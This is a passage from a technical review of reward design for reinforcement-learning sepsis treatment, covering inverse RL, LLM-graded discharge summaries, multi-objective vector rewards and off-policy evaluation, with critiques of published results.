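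Riachi and colleagues point out that this problem has no unique answer, because many rewards can explain the same behaviour. For example, potential-based shaping shifts every Q-value in a state by the same amount and leaves the probabilities in the formula unchanged, so whether the true reward contains such a term cannot be determined from clinicians' choices. The size of the reward also cannot be separated from α, because doubling one and halving the other gives the same probabilities.

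This ambiguity shows up in practice. Yu, Liu and Zhao (2019), in *Inverse reinforcement learning for intelligent mechanical ventilation and sedative dosing*, learned seven weights for a reward based on vital signs, time on the ventilator and whether the breathing tube was removed successfully. Riachi and colleagues compare the resulting policy with one trained on seven equal weights. The learned weights were very different from the equal ones, but the two policies matched clinicians' sedative doses almost equally often (54.2% and 53.5%), and both matched their ventilation decisions more than 99% of the time.

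A learned weight is therefore weak evidence of what clinicians value, which matters for studies that try to discover clinicians' aims. For example, *Truly Batch Apprenticeship Learning with Deep Successor Features* (2019) describes an early attempt to learn the reward behind vasopressor choices in sepsis, partly to find out whether clinicians' true goals match their stated ones.

### DIRL-MT and its seven rewards

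In *Towards more efficient and robust evaluation of sepsis treatment* (2023), Yu and Huang combined inverse reinforcement learning with variables chosen for their link to mortality. They called the system DIRL-MT, for deep inverse reinforcement learning with mini-tree. They used data from 14,012 patients in MIMIC-III, with one-hour steps, 30 state variables and the usual 25 dose combinations.

The mini-tree part looks for the variables that matter most for mortality. It selected the pressure of oxygen in arterial blood (PaO₂) and prothrombin time, a measure of how long blood takes to clot. The inverse part trains a neural network to choose doses and adjusts the weights in the reward to fit clinicians' decisions. Each reward is a sum of terms of the form

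weight · tanh(change in the variable).

Yu and Huang grouped the variables into three pairs and tested every combination of the pairs. They estimated these mortality rates:

| Variables in the reward | Estimated mortality |
|---|---|
| SOFA and quick SOFA (a three-item bedside version) | 14.5% |
| Blood pressure and lactate | 17.2% |
| PaO₂ and prothrombin time | 14.7% |
| SOFA, quick SOFA, blood pressure and lactate | 14.1% |
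| SOFA, quick SOFA, PaO₂ and prothrombin time | 13.9% |
| Blood pressure, lactate, PaO₂ and prothrombin time | 11.3% |
| All six | 12.2% |
| Clinicians' treatment | 14.5% |

Yu and Huang conclude that a good reward balances short-term indicators with variables linked to long-term mortality. The results in the table are hard to explain clinically, though. Using only blood pressure and lactate gave the worst result, and using only PaO₂ and prothrombin time did no better than clinicians, yet using all four gave the best result.

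These percentages are estimates, not observed deaths. Yu and Huang sorted patients' hourly states into 300 clusters, estimated Q-values for clinicians' treatment and plotted mortality against those values. They then estimated each new policy's return and read its mortality off the curve. But each policy was learned from a different reward, so their returns are not on a common scale. The results also do not fit a single falling curve, because the policy learned from the PaO₂ and prothrombin reward had both a slightly higher estimated return and a slightly higher estimated mortality than the policy learned from the SOFA reward.

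If the reward uses blood pressure in mmHg, the tanh function also gives almost the same value for small and large changes. A rise of 2 gives 0.96 and a rise of 20 gives 1.00, so the reward would be continuous but would reflect little more than the direction of the change. Rescaling the readings first would avoid this, but the formula does not include that step. The formula also defines the lactate and prothrombin terms as rises, which usually mean the patient is getting worse. Their weights would have to be negative to penalise this, but the paper does not list the learned weights, so readers cannot check their signs.

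Yu and Huang report that their policies generally recommended 40% less fluid and 35% less vasopressor than clinicians gave. If the learned reward explained clinicians' decisions, the best policy under it should resemble those decisions. This large difference suggests that the reward fitted poorly, that clinicians were far from optimal or that the Q-values were wrong.

### When clinicians are not nearly optimal

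The formula for clinicians' choices allows for occasional mistakes but not for shared habits. If most doctors in a hospital give too much fluid, the program will treat the excess as intentional and reward its effects. Missing information can also distort the reward. For example, if a doctor withholds fluid because of a chest X-ray that is not in the state, the program will attribute the decision to the readings it has.

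Riachi and colleagues argue that treating records as examples of optimal care undermines the aim of improving on current practice. They still think the reward behind clinicians' treatment may be a good starting point for a better reward, since a policy learned offline has to stay fairly close to that treatment anyway.

Learning only from patients who survived does not remove the problem. According to *Smart Imitator*, methods that copied only successful treatment still assumed that the recorded doses were optimal. Survivors also tend to have been less ill. Peng and colleagues built one policy by copying the treatment of similar patients who survived. It recommended no treatment about twice as often as clinicians did and very rarely recommended vasopressors, probably because the survivors had needed less treatment.

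Bovenzi, Carmel and colleagues (2024), in *Pruning the Path to Optimal Care*, tried to remove poor decisions by comparing clinicians with their peers. They grouped readings from 6,224 MIMIC-IV patients with sepsis into 200 clusters and considered five actions: no treatment, ventilation, glucocorticoids, antibiotics and vasoactive drugs. The procedure has three steps:

1. Learn a reward from all the patients' records.
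2. Score each record by how much expected reward its treatment lost compared with the best action under that reward, and discard the half with the largest average losses.
3. Learn a new reward from the remaining half.

The method scores clinicians on their decisions instead of their patients' outcomes, so it does not penalize them for treating sicker patients. But it uses a reward learned from the flawed records to decide which records are flawed. If most clinicians make the same mistake, the method may discard the records of the few who avoided it. The score also counts only the expected reward of the next state, so it undervalues treatments that take longer to work, such as antibiotics.

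In the sepsis results, the learned reward may reflect which states commonly follow treatment rather than which states are healthy. Bovenzi and colleagues judged the readings in the 25 clusters with the highest rewards after pruning to be closer to normal. Average heart rate in these clusters was 86 beats per minute, compared with 91 before pruning. But the average fraction of inspired oxygen was 1.00, so the patients were breathing pure oxygen. Room air contains 21% oxygen, and patients who need 100% usually have severe lung failure. The oxygen value could also come from faulty data.

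Bovenzi and colleagues also found that excluding outlying decisions raised the expected reward more for Black patients with sepsis than for White patients. This could mean that Black patients' treatment had departed further from the consensus. The evidence is only as reliable as the learned reward, which varied a lot between the first and second rounds.

### A reward from discharge summaries

Tan and colleagues used doctors' written accounts instead of their doses. When a patient leaves hospital or dies, a doctor writes a discharge summary describing the illness, the treatment and the result. Tan and colleagues had a large language model, GPT-OSS-120B, read these summaries and grade each stay:

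| Grade | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | Died after an early or sudden collapse that might have been preventable |
| 2 | Died after a prolonged or expected decline |
| 3 | Survived with severe lasting organ failure, or near the end of life |
| 4 | Survived with partial recovery |
| 5 | Survived with good recovery |

The model also gave each summary a relevance score from 0 to 1 for how much it revealed about sepsis treatment. The final cohort had 25,370 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-IV, and 3,877 of the patients died.

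A second program, a neural network, then learned a reward from pairs of patients with different grades. It receives the 48 state variables and the two dose levels at each step and returns a number. Adding up these numbers gives a total R for each patient. The probability that patient i had the better course than patient j is

P(i better than j) = exp(Rᵢ) / (exp(Rᵢ) + exp(Rⱼ)).

The printed formula repeats patient i's total in the denominator, which would make every probability one half. If the totals are 2.0 and 0.5, for example, the probability is 82%. Training adjusts the network until patients with better grades tend to have higher totals.

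Not all pairs count equally. Tan and colleagues minimise

w · log(1 + exp(m − (Rᵢ − Rⱼ))),

where i is the patient with the better grade. The weight w is the difference in grades multiplied by both relevance scores, and the margin m also grows with the difference in grades. A pair with grades 5 and 2 and relevance scores of 0.9 and 0.8 has a weight of 2.16. A pair with grades 5 and 4 and relevance scores of 0.5 has a weight of 0.25. A further penalty discourages large rewards, and the final rewards are squeezed into the range from −1 to 1.

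The reward can change gradually even though the grades are whole numbers, because the network can respond to small changes in each reading. However, SOFA is one of its 48 inputs, so crossing a SOFA cut-off can still cause a jump. Each grade applies to a whole stay, so the network has to learn how much each step contributed, but very different step rewards can add up to the same total.

Three clinicians read 150 of the summaries to check the grades. The model gave the same grade as a clinician 72% of the time, and two clinicians agreed with each other 74% of the time. Weighted kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and gives more weight to large disagreements, was 0.910 between the model and clinicians and 0.917 between clinicians, where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement on relevance was lower, at 0.661 and 0.684 respectively.

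The model therefore grades these notes much as clinicians do. Some of the agreement is easy to achieve because a summary usually makes clear whether the patient died, which alone separates grades 1 and 2 from the rest. The clinicians also used the same notes and grading scheme as the model, so the agreement doesn't show that the grades measure how good the doses were.

### Comparing four rewards

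Tan and colleagues compared the learned reward with the survival, SOFA-lactate and NEWS2 rewards, and repeated the correlations with outcomes on 4,404 patients from an Amsterdam database. That database lacked four of the variables, so they trained a second version of the reward without them on the Boston data and applied it unchanged to the Amsterdam patients.

| Reward | Days free of organ support: Boston | Days free of organ support: Amsterdam | Death: Boston | Death: Amsterdam |
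|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | 0.48 | 0.74 | −0.57 | −0.69 |
| Survival only | 0.38 | 0.68 | −0.64 | −0.76 |
| SOFA and lactate | 0.30 | 0.67 | −0.63 | −0.72 |
| NEWS2 | 0.22 | 0.60 | −0.48 | −0.56 |

The learned reward tracks days free of organ support best in both cities, but its lead over the SOFA-lactate reward is much smaller in Amsterdam (0.74 compared with 0.67). When Tan and colleagues shuffled the grades among patients and retrained, the correlations nearly disappeared, so the grades carry information.

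The learned reward's weaker correlation with death is less of a drawback than it looks, because this reward has to infer the outcome from readings and doses, while the other three do not. With 15% of patients dying, even a reward that ranked every survivor above every patient who died would reach a correlation of only about −0.62, assuming no two patients had the same total reward. By the same arithmetic, a correlation of −0.57 means that, when a survivor is paired with a patient who died, the learned reward ranks the survivor higher about 95% of the time.

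The learned reward's advantage on organ support comes partly from its inputs. A day counts as free of organ support only if the patient receives no vasopressors, ventilation or dialysis. The reward's inputs include the vasopressor dose and ventilation status at each step, so it can give lower values whenever a patient is on support. The reward also correlates more strongly with discharge location than SOFA-lactate does (0.59 compared with 0.40), but the grading instructions include guidance on how to take that location into account.

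Tan and colleagues then trained a policy on each reward, using conservative Q-learning with the same state, network and settings. For each patient, they measured how far clinicians' doses were from the policy's recommendations. They then tested whether patients with larger differences did worse, after adjusting for age, SOFA, lactate and other signs of severity. These are the Boston results for an increase of one standard deviation in the difference:

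| Reward used in training | Odds of death | Days free of organ support | Hours until shock resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discharge summaries | × 1.62 | −0.84 | +7.8 |
| Survival only | × 1.65 | −0.62 | +5.1 |
| SOFA and lactate | × 1.65 | −0.64 | +5.4 |
| NEWS2 | × 1.36 | −0.49 | +6.5 |
| None (random doses) | × 0.99 | +0.21 | −4.2 |

Patients treated as the learned policy recommends had more days free of organ support and came out of shock sooner. Following this policy was linked with survival about as strongly as following the survival or SOFA-lactate policies. Among policies retrained in Amsterdam, the one using the learned reward again had the strongest links with both measures of recovery, although its link with days free of organ support was only slightly stronger than that of the policy using survival alone (−0.59 compared with −0.52).

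Tan and colleagues stress that these are associations, and the row for random doses shows how misleading they can be. Matching random doses can't help anyone, yet patients whose treatment differed more from them came out of shock about four hours sooner. This is probably because the measure partly reflects how much treatment a patient received. With five dose levels, a random dose differs from no drug by 2 levels on average, but from the middle dose by 1.2. Untreated patients therefore tend to show larger differences, and they recover faster because they are less ill.

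The same effect could favour the learned policy. The policy recommends minimal treatment for less severely ill patients, so the patients whose treatment differs most from its recommendations are often those who received more drugs. Almost by definition, they would have fewer days free of organ support. Adjusting for initial severity cannot fully correct this, because some patients become sicker later.

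### Hindsight in the notes

Doctors write discharge summaries after they know how the stay ended, and the outcome can change how they explain the treatment. They may describe a litre of fluid as timely resuscitation if the patient recovered and mention fluid overload if the patient died. The language model would then grade similar care differently, and the reward would attribute the difference in outcome to the dose when it may have been due to chance. A survival reward also depends on the outcome, but it doesn't include a doctor's judgement of the treatment.

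The two lowest grades are especially open to hindsight. A sudden death gets grade 1 and an expected one gets grade 2, so the network learns to rank expected deaths higher. But a death can seem inevitable in hindsight even if it didn't beforehand, and a doctor may be more likely to describe it that way if the patient had cancer or kidney failure before admission. The ranking also reflects a value judgement that a prolonged death is better than a sudden one, which many patients and families might disagree with.

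The summary also covers the whole hospital stay, while the network receives at most 72 hours of data, from 24 hours before the diagnosis of sepsis to 48 hours after it. If a patient recovers from sepsis but has a severe stroke two weeks later, the grade may fall from 5 to 3, and training will then lower the rewards for the early doses. Decisions about care also affect the grades, because the instructions strongly favour grade 3 for a surviving patient who moves to hospice care, even if the early treatment was excellent.

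Relevance scores are meant to limit such errors by giving less weight to summaries with little information about sepsis, but they are imperfect. For example, the excerpt Tan and colleagues published describes a patient who briefly needed norepinephrine, received two coronary stents and went home. The model graded the stay 4 because of the patient's chronic heart failure and gave it a relevance of 0.82, although the excerpt is mostly about heart disease. Removing the relevance scores lowered the correlation with days free of organ support only from 0.48 to 0.44.

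Researchers could measure the effect of hindsight by having clinicians grade the same patients from notes written during the first 72 hours, without knowing the outcome. If those grades ranked the survivors differently, the discharge summaries would be adding information from later events. Tan and colleagues suggest using notes written throughout the stay to learn rewards that change over time. Each judgement would then be closer in time to the doses it concerns, although notes written during treatment still reflect what the doctor believed at the time.

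## Keeping several rewards separate in a vector

The rewards described so far, handmade or learned, all give the program one number per step. A designer who cares about survival, organ function and side effects must therefore decide in advance how to weigh them against each other. A vector-valued reward postpones that decision by giving each objective its own number at every step. The return is then also a list of numbers, and the program can compare treatments on each objective separately.

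### Four ways to dose fluid

Suppose doctors could follow one of four dosing rules, with these results:

| Dosing rule | Patients who survive | Patients who avoid fluid overload |
|---|---|---|
| A: generous fluid | 88% | 50% |
| B: moderate fluid | 85% | 64% |
| C: little fluid, early norepinephrine | 80% | 90% |
| D: moderate fluid, late norepinephrine | 84% | 60% |

Rule D is worse than B on both objectives, so nobody has a reason to choose it. One policy dominates another if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. A policy that no other policy dominates is Pareto-optimal, and these policies form the Pareto front. Here A, B and C are Pareto-optimal. Choosing among them means deciding how many deaths to accept to prevent fluid overload.

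The usual shortcut is a weighted sum:

score = w · survival + (1 − w) · overload avoided.

With w = 0.9, rule A scores highest, at 84.2. With w = 0.7, rule C scores highest, at 83.0. A and C tie at 81.7 when w is about 0.83, but B scores 81.5 there, so B is not the best rule at any weight. A designer who tried one weight after another would never find B, although many doctors might prefer the compromise. Lizotte and Laber (2016), in *Multi-Objective Markov Decision Processes for Data-Driven Decision Support*, give a similar example, in which two extreme treatments keep a moderate one from being selected.

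Randomly giving A to five in eight patients and C to the rest would result in an average of 85% surviving and 65% avoiding overload, slightly better than B. But patients would probably object to a random choice of medicines, as Hayes, Rădulescu and colleagues (2021) point out in *A Practical Guide to Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning and Planning*.

Hayes and colleagues give several reasons for not fixing the weights in advance. Designers usually adjust the weights by trial and error until the policy looks acceptable, which leaves most trade-offs unexamined. Engineers also end up making a decision that belongs to the people affected. A single score makes the program's choices hard to explain. A doctor who asks why it ranks C above A learns more from "8 points less survival, 40 points less overload" than from a difference of 6.4. If priorities change, a program trained on one set of weights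 needs retraining.

Averages can also hide how outcomes combine in individual patients. Suppose 80% of patients survive under some policy and 80% avoid overload. If the patients who die are the same ones who develop overload, 80% avoid both, but if they are different patients, only 60% do. When people care about their own result, Hayes and colleagues recommend applying preferences to each patient's outcomes before averaging.

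Pareto-optimality rules out few options when there are many objectives. If the values of 25 doses were unrelated from one objective to the next, about 4 doses would be undominated on two objectives and about 17 on five. Real objectives such as SOFA and lactate overlap, which lowers the number, but having many objectives can still leave the doctor with most of the original choices.

Lizotte and Laber measured how many drugs each method leaves to choose from, using data from a schizophrenia drug trial with 1,460 patients. The two objectives were symptoms and body weight. Of the five starting drugs, weighted sums left an average of 2.26 per patient and Pareto-optimality left 4.14. A third rule, which ignores differences too small to matter in practice, left 4.30 when they set that threshold at 2.5 percentile points. Lizotte and Laber regard the extra choice as an advantage because a doctor can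 then consider allergies or cost. But the last two methods rule out less than one of the five drugs on average, which gives the doctor little guidance.

### Organ scores in the state and in the reward

Most versions of Liu and colleagues' heparin system use a vector of organ scores to describe the patient's state, not as the reward. The simplest version, a table of Q-values, uses only the total SOFA score as the state.

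Since every version rewards only the change in the total, a one-point improvement in the lungs and a one-point worsening in the kidneys cancel out. A vector-valued reward would be +1 for the lungs, −1 for the kidneys and 0 for the other four organs.

Separating the organs does not make any of the scores smoother. In a vector of SOFA grades, a fall in platelets from 149 to 102 would still give a reward of 0, and starting norepinephrine would still count as worse circulation. That penalty would at least appear under circulation, where a clinician could spot it. A designer who wants rewards that are both separate and smoother could use the six cxSOFA scores as six rewards, after correcting the faulty formulas.

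### Ordering laboratory tests

An early use of vector rewards in intensive care was to schedule blood tests rather than choose doses. *An Optimal Policy for Patient Laboratory Tests in Intensive Care Units* (Cheng, Prasad and Engelhardt, 2018) used records of 6,060 MIMIC-III patients to learn when to order four tests: white blood cell count, lactate, creatinine and blood urea nitrogen (the last two measure kidney function). Too few tests can delay treatment, while too many cost money and can make patients anaemic. The program decides every hour which tests to order, and a statistical model estimates the readings between measurements.

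Each test earns four separate rewards:

| Reward | What the program receives for ordering a test |
|---|---|
| SOFA | 1 if the predicted SOFA score has risen by at least 2 points since the previous hour |
| Treatment | 1 for each type of treatment, such as antibiotics or dialysis, given in the next hour |
| Information | More, the further the predicted result is from the last measured one, above a minimum |
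| Cost | −exp(−hours since the last test / 6) |

The penalty for repeating a test is 0.85 after one hour and 0.02 after 24 hours. The SOFA reward is stepped, since a one-point rise gives a reward of zero.

The program learns a Q-value for each of the four rewards, adapting Lizotte and Laber's method to longer records. It then orders a test only if

Q(no test) < Q(test) + ε

holds for every reward, where ε is a slack that the designer can set separately for each one. Cheng and colleagues used slack only for cost. Without it, the program would almost never order a test, because testing always costs more than not testing. The slack therefore does much the same job as a weight, and they chose its size so that the program would recommend about as many tests as clinicians had ordered in the training data.

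On the test patients, they report 44% fewer orders for white cell counts than clinicians had placed (12,358 compared with 22,172) and 27% fewer for lactate. But they counted only the program's first recommendation of a test between any two of the clinicians' orders, reasoning that the program made any later ones as if nobody had acted on the first. Under this rule, even a program that recommended a test every hour could exceed the clinicians' total by at most about 11%. Since the slack had already matched the totals in training, much of the 44% may come from the counting rule.

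The recommended white cell counts also came earlier, on average 13.2 hours before a major treatment, compared with 9.1 hours for clinicians. An earlier test does not necessarily lead to earlier treatment, because the result might still have been normal.

Riachi and colleagues object that tests do not change a patient's SOFA score, while the model omits treatments that do. They describe the SOFA reward as a penalty for rising scores, which could discourage testing in the sickest patients. However, the formula Cheng and colleagues printed rewards a test when the score has risen. The missing treatments are still a problem, because doctors often test and treat for the same reason, and the treatment reward then credits the test with a decision the doctor would have made anyway.

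Riachi and colleagues also found the evaluation's results implausible. A policy that ordered tests at random in 1% of hours appeared to gain more information than clinicians, who tested far more often. They suspect the cause was a poor model of how often clinicians order tests.

### Letting severity scores rule out doses

Shirali, Schubert and Alaa (2023), in *Pruning the Way to Reliable Policies*, use a vector reward to select fluid and vasopressor doses. They regard SOFA and lactate as too unreliable to choose the best dose but good enough to identify poor ones. They therefore use all the rewards to narrow the list of doses, then survival alone to choose among the rest.

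The vector contains five rewards. One is +100 for survival to 90 days or −100 for death. Two others are given for a drop in SOFA, one over a single time step and the other over two, and the remaining two do the same for lactate. The program learns a separate Q-value for each reward.

The ordinary learning equation needs the best next dose, but with five rewards the best dose depends on the weights. Shirali and colleagues therefore draw random weights for each update, favouring weights under which the recorded dose looks good. They use these weights to decide how likely each next dose is and update all five Q-values:

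Q(s, a) ← r + γ · average of Q(s′, a′) over the next doses a′,

where Q and r are now lists of five numbers. As in conservative Q-learning, a penalty lowers the values of doses that clinicians rarely gave.

The program then shortens the list of doses for each state:

1. It draws random weights at least 75 times, three times the number of possible doses.
2. For each draw, it picks one dose at random, with better odds for doses that have a higher weighted Q-value. A setting called β controls how much better the odds are.
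3. It keeps every dose that it picked at least once and discards the others.

A second round of Q-learning uses only the survival reward and the remaining doses.

This differs from removing dominated doses because the program relies on weighted sums. A high β can eliminate a compromise such as rule B above, and a low β can keep a dominated dose by chance.

The designer still chooses a probability distribution over the weights. In the settings Shirali and colleagues describe for their simulators, each intermediate reward has ten times the average weight of survival. With five rewards, survival gets an average weight of 2.4% and each of the other four gets 24.4%. If they used the same settings for hospital records without rescaling the rewards, the difference between survival and death would be worth about as much as a lasting fall of 7 SOFA points. The final choice is based on survival alone,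 but only among the doses that remain after pruning. Pruning can therefore change the best policy, which potential-based shaping does not do under its stated conditions.

They first tested the method in a simplified sepsis simulator where antibiotics, vasopressors and ventilation are each either on or off. A simulated patient earned +100 for discharge and −100 for death, but the program received this final reward in only 10% of cases. Intermediate rewards came from the vital signs. With ordinary Q-learning on a weighted sum, raising the intermediate weight from 0.1 to 1 cut the return from 2 to −8, which was worse than using the final reward alone. The pruning method gave similar returns at all the weights they tried. Ordinary Q-learning did about as well as pruning when the weights were well chosen, so pruning helps when they are poorly chosen.

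This is the most direct evidence that the weights matter, because Shirali and colleagues could run each policy on new simulated patients. However, the simulator changes vital signs according to simple fixed probabilities, so the size of the drop is weak evidence about real sepsis.

They then used 20,912 MIMIC-III stays, of which 4,917 ended in death within 90 days. The state was one of 752 clusters, so the system combines a vector reward with a discrete description of the patient. The table shows the best version of each competing method and three strengths of pruning. The figures after ± are standard errors over ten training runs:

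| Policy | Estimated value | Doses left, out of 25 | Clinician's dose still available |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinicians | 51.9 | | |
| Conservative Q-learning | 35 ± 21 | 25 | 100% |
| Batch-constrained Q-learning | 51 ± 22 | Not reported | Not reported |
| Mild pruning (β = 20) | 32 ± 12 | 19.7 | 94.7% |
| Medium pruning (β = 40) | 41 ± 15 | 11.6 | 83.3% |
| Strict pruning (β = 160) | 66 ± 19 | 4.1 | 49.4% |

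Only the strictest pruning has a higher estimated value than the clinicians (66 against 51.9), and its lead of 14 is smaller than its standard error. Without discounting, these values correspond to 83% and 76% survival. The estimates also tended to rise as policies came closer to clinicians' practice, which Shirali and colleagues attribute partly to a bias in the evaluation method.

They also checked how well the Q-values separated patients who lived from those who died. Mortality was about 24 to 25 percentage points higher in the quarter of cases with the lowest Q-values than in the quarter with the highest. The gap was 23 to 25 points with plain conservative Q-learning, so pruning made little difference on this measure.

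Strict pruning kept the clinician's dose about half the time. Four doses picked at random would include it only 16% of the time, so the pruning reflects clinical practice to some extent. But the batch-constrained policy agreed with clinicians 43% of the time with a single recommendation.

Medium pruning mainly removed extreme doses and combinations that Shirali and colleagues call incoherent, such as little fluid with a high dose of vasopressor. That combination may be right for a patient who already has too much fluid. SOFA also counts vasopressor use as organ failure, and this bias could help remove a dose the patient needs.

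### One policy for any set of weights

A program can also take the weights as an input, so a doctor can change the priorities without retraining it. In *Benchmarking Offline Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning in Critical Care*, Bansal and Sharma (2025) tested three such programs on MIMIC-IV with two objectives, survival and a shorter stay. The most successful was a decision transformer, which learns to predict treatment from the course of a record, using a network related to those behind chatbots. The other two, both called CPQL, extend conservative Q-learning. For comparison, Bansal and Sharma also trained three ordinary programs with equal weights on the two objectives.

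They estimated each policy's value in two ways. Weighted importance sampling gives more weight to patients whose treatment resembled the policy's choices, and fitted Q evaluation learns a Q-function for the policy. Higher values are better:

| Policy | Equal weights: importance sampling | Equal weights: fitted Q | Survival only: importance sampling | Survival only: fitted Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
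| Decision transformer | 0.881 | 0.575 | 0.913 | 0.529 |
| Conditioned CPQL | 0.714 | 0.323 | 0.707 | 0.352 |
| Adaptive CPQL | 0.874 | 0.255 | 0.760 | 0.325 |
| Copy of clinicians' choices | 0.475 | 0.565 | 0.045 | 0.529 |
| Conservative Q-learning | 0.883 | 0.546 | 0.883 | 0.502 |
| Double deep Q-network | 0.664 | 0.571 | 0.664 | 0.574 |

The two methods rank different policies first. When only survival counts, the double deep Q-network comes first under fitted Q evaluation but fifth of six under importance sampling. The policy that copies clinicians' choices ties for second under one method and comes last under the other.

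Many of the importance sampling estimates are also very uncertain. For survival only, the decision transformer's confidence interval is 0.62 wide and conditioned CPQL's is 0.92 wide. The fitted Q intervals are only about 0.002 wide, but they don't account for errors in the learned Q-function.

Bansal and Sharma conclude that the decision transformer is more flexible than programs with fixed reward weights. The fairest comparison uses equal weights, the only ones the fixed-weight programs were trained for. With those weights, the transformer scores about the same as conservative Q-learning under importance sampling (0.881 and 0.883) and barely higher than the double deep Q-network under fitted Q evaluation (0.575 and 0.571).

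They attribute the constant scores of the fixed-weight programs to their fixed training. But a fixed policy's score should still change with the weights used to evaluate it, unless it does equally well on both objectives. Under importance sampling, conservative Q-learning scores 0.883 and the double deep Q-network scores 0.664 at all 11 sets of weights. It is unlikely that each policy scores the same on both objectives to three decimal places, so an error in the evaluation seems more likely.

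The transformer's response to the weights is also doubtful. With a weight of 0.1 on survival and 0.9 on length of stay, its fitted Q score is 0.643. This is an average of its scores on the two objectives, so at least one of them must be 0.643 or higher. But the transformer scores only 0.529 with all the weight on survival and 0.588 with all the weight on length of stay. The mixed weights therefore produced a better policy for at least one objective than putting all the weight on that objective did, which should not happen if the transformer has learned the Pareto front.

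Length of stay is a risky objective because a patient who dies early also has a short stay. Bansal and Sharma don't say how their reward treats such cases. If it counts them as successes, a policy with many early deaths could be Pareto-optimal because no other policy has shorter stays.

### Requiring no loss on any objective

A designer can rule out such policies by requiring a minimum result on each objective. *Offline Guarded Safe Reinforcement Learning for Medical Treatment Optimization Strategies* uses SOFA as the reward and sets separate safety limits for measures of vulnerable organs. *Multi-Objective SPIBB* (Satija, Pineau and colleagues, 2021) uses clinicians' results as the minimum. The user still chooses weights, but the algorithm searches only for policies whose estimated results are at least as good as clinicians' on every objective.

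The sepsis experiment used 20,954 MIMIC-III patients, 750 clusters and the usual 25 doses. One reward was +100 for survival and −100 for death. The other was −10 whenever the policy chose a dose that clinicians had given fewer than ten times in that cluster. This second reward measures how much evidence there is for a dose, not how the patient is doing. It also changes in a single step, from the full penalty at nine examples to none at ten.

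In each cluster, the program solves a small optimization problem with two conditions. For each reward, the new mix of doses must have an average estimated advantage over clinicians' treatment of at least zero. The program must also stay close to clinicians' practice where data are sparse:

sum over doses of e · |new probability − clinicians' probability| ≤ ε,

where e is larger for doses with fewer examples. These are some of the estimated results on test patients:

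| Weights | Method | Survival return | Rare-treatment penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| | Clinicians | 64.8 | 13.6 |
| Survival only | Weighted sum | 97.7 | 27.6 |
| Survival only | With both conditions | 66.1 | 13.4 |
| Equal | Weighted sum | 87.2 | 2.4 |
| Equal | With both conditions | 86.8 | 2.5 |
| Rare treatments only | Weighted sum | 58.3 | 0.04 |
| Rare treatments only | With both conditions | 76.1 | 0.07 |

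The conditions protect whichever objective the user leaves out. When the user asks only for fewer rare treatments, survival falls below the clinicians' level under the weighted sum but not under the restricted method. When the user asks only for survival, the weighted sum doubles the use of rare treatments. Its survival return of 97.7 would mean that almost nobody died, which is implausible for any change in fluid and vasopressor doses. This figure probably comes from relying on doses with very few examples.

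With equal weights, the conditions make almost no difference, so the second reward alone was enough to prevent this. The policy with equal weights meets both minimum requirements and has a survival return of 86.8. A search for survival alone under the same requirements should therefore have done at least as well, but it reached only 66.1. Satija and colleagues tuned their settings on validation data. If this tuning set a tighter limit on departures from clinicians' practice in the survival-only case, that would explain the gap.

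They also compared the policies' recommendations with clinicians' choices. In 722 of the 750 clusters, clinicians most often gave no vasopressor. A policy trained only on survival recommended a vasopressor in 562 of these clusters, the same kind of aggressive treatment that Ji and colleagues had found in the AI Clinician. The restricted policy with equal weights recommended a vasopressor in 93 of them.

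Satija and colleagues compared their method with the simpler approach of deleting rare treatments from the data. When they deleted all treatments with fewer than 100 examples, the survival return of an ordinary policy fell to 11.3. Their method instead gave rarity a separate reward, which preserved the information lost by deletion, and reached 86.8 with the same threshold.

The method has a mathematical guarantee that, with high probability, no objective falls far below the clinicians' level. The guarantee assumes that the cluster contains everything relevant about the patient, so it offers little protection against the confounding that affects other cluster-based systems.

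### Who chooses, and from what evidence

With vector rewards, someone can choose the final trade-off after seeing the options. Hayes and colleagues suggest showing users the results of every policy if there are few policies, or asking them to compare pairs if there are many. In sepsis, it is not obvious who the user should be. A hospital manager may care more about length of stay than a patient does, and many patients are too ill to say what they want. *Foundation Pareto Flow Policy for Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a system that accepts preferences in words, but the sentences must follow fixed templates, and its tests cover only simulated control tasks.

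Priorities may also change during treatment. A family may accept aggressive treatment on the first day and put comfort first on the fifth. Most estimates of a policy's value assume that doctors follow it to the end, so they do not apply if the doctors switch policies halfway. Lizotte and Laber addressed this by recommending a drug only if it remained a good choice whichever of the recommended drugs the patient took later. This stricter rule cut the average number of drugs to choose from in their trial from 4.30 to 2.56.

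Their trial also assigned the starting drugs at random, which gave direct evidence about each of them. Sepsis records lack this randomization, so a policy that puts all the weight on one objective may depend on doses that clinicians seldom gave. In that case, the points at the ends of the Pareto front are the least reliable, but a chart of the front would not show this.

Choosing a policy after seeing the estimates adds a further error. Suppose 11 policies have the same true survival rate, and their estimates have independent standard errors of 5 percentage points. On average, the policy with the highest estimate will appear about 8 points better than it is. Estimation error also makes the front uncertain. In the fluid example, B dominates D by one point of survival and four points of avoided overload, but with errors of that size, D could easily be the better rule.

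Doctors therefore need to see each policy's results alongside the number of past patients who received similar treatment. They could then rule out a policy whose results are based on the equivalent of 20 patients before weighing survival against side effects.

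## Testing whether one reward is better than another

To compare two rewards, such as one based on SOFA and one based on cxSOFA, researchers can train a policy on each and compare how well the policies would treat patients. They can't ethically try untested policies on patients, so they estimate the results from existing hospital records, a method called off-policy evaluation. The errors in these estimates can easily exceed the difference between the two policies' results.

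### Weighting patients by their treatment

Weighted importance sampling gives most weight to patients whose recorded doses the new policy would probably have chosen too. Each patient's weight is

product over all steps of (new policy's probability of the recorded dose / clinicians' probability of that dose).

If the policy would choose the recorded dose 80% of the time and clinicians chose it 40% of the time, the ratio for that step is 2. The estimated value of the policy, in the form that Luo and colleagues give, is

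sum of (weight × return) / sum of weights.

Because the ratios multiply, the weights quickly become extreme. A ratio of 1.5 at each of 18 steps gives a weight of about 1,500, while a ratio of 0.5 at each step gives a weight close to zero. Suppose ten patients have these weights:

| Patients | Weight of each | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Patient A | 40 | Survived |
| Patient B | 6 | Died |
| Eight others | 0.5 | Six survived, two died |

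The weights add up to 50, and the estimated survival is (40 + 6 × 0.5) / 50 = 86%. If patient A had died, the estimate would have been 6%. The effective sample size measures this dependence on a few patients:

(sum of weights)² / sum of squared weights = 2,500 / 1,638 = 1.5.

These ten patients therefore provide about as much information as one or two equally weighted ones.

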